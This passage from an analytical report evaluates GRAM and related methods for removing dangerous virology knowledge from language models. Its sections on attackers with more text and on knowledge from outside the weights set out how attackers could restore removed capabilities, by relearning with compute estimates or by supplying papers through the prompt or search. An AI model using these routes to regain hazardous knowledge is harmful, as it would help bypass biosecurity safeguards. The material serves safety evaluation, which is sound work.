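The results for GRAM and SGTM are based on loss, which Roland and colleagues call a strong predictor of performance on real tasks. But a model can lose much of its specialist knowledge with only a small rise in average loss. For example, if removing a module raises the loss by 1.0 on each of five specialist terms in a 100-token passage and leaves the other tokens unchanged, the average rises by only 0.05. Yet the model gives each of those terms 63% less probability. Depending on the task, that drop might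 make the model useless or hardly matter.

Averages can also hide damage to neighbouring fields. If immunology made up 0.1% of the core text in the GRAM experiments and the loss on immunology rose by 0.5, the average core loss would rise by 0.0005. A compute ratio close to 1 on core text therefore doesn't rule out serious harm to the subjects closest to virology. Researchers would have to test those subjects separately to detect it, as Jin and colleagues did when they found losses in ordinary biology and health.

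### Training after pretraining

After pretraining a frontier model, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions before releasing it. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this further training would reinforce or erode the separation between modules, and they list instruction-tuning a GRAM model as an open problem.

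One difficulty is deciding which modules to leave on during further training. If the virology module is on, the core might come to depend on it, but if it is off, the module later has to work with a core that has changed since the two trained together. Reinforcement learning adds a labelling problem, because the model writes much of its own training text, which nobody has sorted into domains.

REX provides the closest evidence. After training on 250 million tokens of instruction data and deletion of the new experts, the three models kept at least 52% of the original reduction in their WMDP biology scores and at least 78% of the reduction in their cybersecurity scores. But the instruction data excluded the life-science subsets, and the tests did not include reinforcement learning. A company that wants a good biology assistant would presumably train on biology tasks at this stage.

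### Attackers with more text

The GRAM relearning test used a sample of 500,000 tokens, which represents a limited attacker. The longest relearning test on the 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models used nearly 600 times as much text.

The adapters, which brought a filtered base close to a model that had seen everything, suggest what a well-supplied attacker would need. At 5 billion parameters, one pass through a domain's 250 million tokens costs:

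6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁸) = 7.5 × 10¹⁸

This is 0.25% of the pretraining compute. The same fraction of a frontier run would be about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 400 times the compute used to pretrain the 5-billion-parameter model. Needing that much compute would stop many attackers, but no experiment shows that the fraction stays the same as models grow.

At larger model sizes, a fixed amount of text restored a smaller part of the lost performance. Nobody measured what full recovery would require at each size, so the results don't fully support Anthropic's claim that attempts to bypass the protection became relatively more difficult and expensive as models grew.

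### Knowledge from outside the weights

Deleting a module doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. If a user pastes in a virology paper, the attention layers can carry information from the paper into the answer without any change to the weights. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

Search tools make the problem worse because the user no longer needs to have the documents. A model that can write its own queries could look up an unfamiliar term, read the result and search again. It would still need enough background to judge which documents are relevant and correct, so removal might make it slower and less reliable. The GRAM experiments couldn't measure this because their 800-million-parameter models could process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 words, which is too few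 to hold most scientific papers.

A model may also work out missing knowledge from what remains. The missing step then appears only in the model's reasoning or answer, and there is no suspicious document to find. This is a greater concern for frontier models than for the small ones in these experiments, because frontier models can reason at length and check their intermediate results.

The reply under the GRAM post on LessWrong, which defended the method against this objection, relied partly on the extra compute that reading requires. For an attacker with public weights, that cost is small. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so reading 100,000 tokens with a 5-billion-parameter model costs:

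2 × (5 × 10⁹) × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

That is about one three-millionth of the model's training compute. The compute needed would matter more to someone who had to supply millions of tokens for every question.

The reply's other argument, that the developer can monitor the prompt, is stronger for closed models. Removal would force an attacker to supply material that a classifier can recognise, whereas an ordinary model might need only a short, innocent-looking question. The developer would also have to monitor search results and the model's reasoning.

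### Use in production

In July 2026, Anthropic said it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. It also had not tested the method at frontier scale or in a production training pipeline. Roland and colleagues expect that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

The unexpected result at 5 billion parameters illustrates the risk. The researchers changed one part of the training procedure, and a setting chosen on smaller models was no longer right. In an experiment, this mistake produces one odd point on a graph, but a company that made it in a frontier run might not find out until it had used most of its compute.

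Filtering is easier to adopt because it changes the training data but not the training procedure. Shilov and colleagues describe it as increasingly common among frontier developers. But filtering gives every user of a model the same capabilities. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI still relied on refusals and vetting to treat users differently.
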